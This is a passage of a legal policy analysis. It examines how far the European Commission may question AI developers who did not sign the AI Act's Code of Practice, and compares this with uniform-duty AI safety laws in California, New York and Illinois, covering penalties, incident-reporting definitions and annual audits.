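One limit is that Article 91 lets the Commission request only the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep and additional information necessary to assess compliance. A question whose real purpose was to make refusal unpleasant would fail the necessity test. The EU's Court of Justice has enforced a similar rule in competition cases. In 2016 it annulled a request that had sent the cement maker HeidelbergCement a very long questionnaire, because the Commission had explained its suspicions too vaguely to show why it needed the answers.

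Proportionality also means that the burden must not go beyond what the purpose requires. If a developer outside the Code has already sent a full gap analysis and its test results, the Commission would struggle to justify a second long questionnaire on the same points. Equal treatment is the broadest limit, and it requires the Commission to treat comparable situations alike unless it has an objective reason not to.

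The Commission's best argument is that developers who follow a code or standard and those who do not are in different situations, and that the lawmakers said so. Under Article 53, developers who neither adhere to an approved code nor meet a European standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Commission needs information to do this, so it is natural for these developers to face more questions. The first requests appear to follow this logic. According to Mätzler, they show that the Office expects developers either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters another way.

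A developer that refused to sign the Code could also challenge that last phrase. The law requires developers to comply with the Act, and the Code is only one way of doing so. If officials measure every alternative against the Code's chapters, developers that didn't sign must in effect follow a document they had a right to reject, and some of its commitments, in Meta's view, go well beyond the Act. The Scientific Panel includes Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped to write the safety chapter. They know the chapter's purpose very well, but a developer defending a different approach might wonder how open they are to it.

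A developer that refused to sign would also point out that Article 53 distinguishes developers by whether they adhere to a code, and does not mention signing. If a developer carried out every measure in the Code but declined to sign on its lawyers' advice, the Commission would struggle to find an objective reason to ask it more questions than a signatory that did half as much. The Commission would have the same difficulty with the Transparency chapter, since the Office learns almost nothing from a developer's signing it.

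Courts would probably give the Commission wide discretion over which developers to examine. An authority with limited staff may set priorities, and in its 1993 *Wood Pulp* judgment the Court of Justice held that a company that had broken competition law could not escape a penalty because another had gone unpunished. A developer that had broken the rules would therefore gain little by arguing that the Office had examined it more often than a signatory. The principle of equal treatment is likely to help it more in a dispute over an excessive request or the size of a fine.

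The case might take years to reach a judge. According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a first request can be fined for not answering only after the Commission has sent another. A court might then rule that a simple request is not binding enough to be challenged. In that case, the developer would have to answer under protest or wait for a decision it could contest. Meanwhile, it would bear the burden whether or not the Commission was entitled to impose it. Roughly the same problem troubled the American judges who cancelled the workplace safety directive in 1999.

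On balance, the Commission can lawfully ask non-signatories more questions about matters that signatories have already explained. Its legal position would be weak if it examined non-signatories more often regardless of what they had disclosed. It can therefore vary scrutiny according to what developers have disclosed, but it largely cannot use scrutiny to push them into signing.

### American states without a code

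California, New York and Illinois avoid this problem by imposing the same duties on every developer their laws cover, so a company can't get a different status by signing something. California's SB 53 has one partial exception, which is that the state may accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule. This replaces one duty with another and does not promise lighter oversight.

Under uniform duties there is nothing to sign, so companies have no incentive to sign and then do nothing. Nor can anyone dispute whether non-signatories are comparable with signatories. But careful developers get no relief from scrutiny, and officials can't learn anything about a company from whether it signs. Prosecutors still choose whom to pursue, so scrutiny could differ between companies without an announced rule.

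Uniform duties also leave open which incidents count. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but its definition covers loss of control over a model only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. On that reading, the Hugging Face break-in would not qualify as a loss-of-control incident. New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours does not help with incidents that fall outside the definition.

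The larger weakness is that the penalties are too small. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is roughly a fiftieth of the 50 million euros a year that the hypothetical developer would save by skipping its safety work. Even if the state examined it every year and found every breach, the developer would comply only if prosecutors could count about fifty separate violations. New York's maximum of $3 million for repeat violations changes little. The AI Act's ceiling of 3% of turnover could make the same developer comply if the Commission examined it often enough.

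Illinois comes closest to replacing selective scrutiny. From 2028, every large developer must undergo an independent audit each year, so nobody can game the choice of whom to examine. But the auditors will judge each developer against the developer's own framework, which leaves the chance of finding a real danger low. The AI Office has the power to look much deeper but may seldom have the staff to do it.
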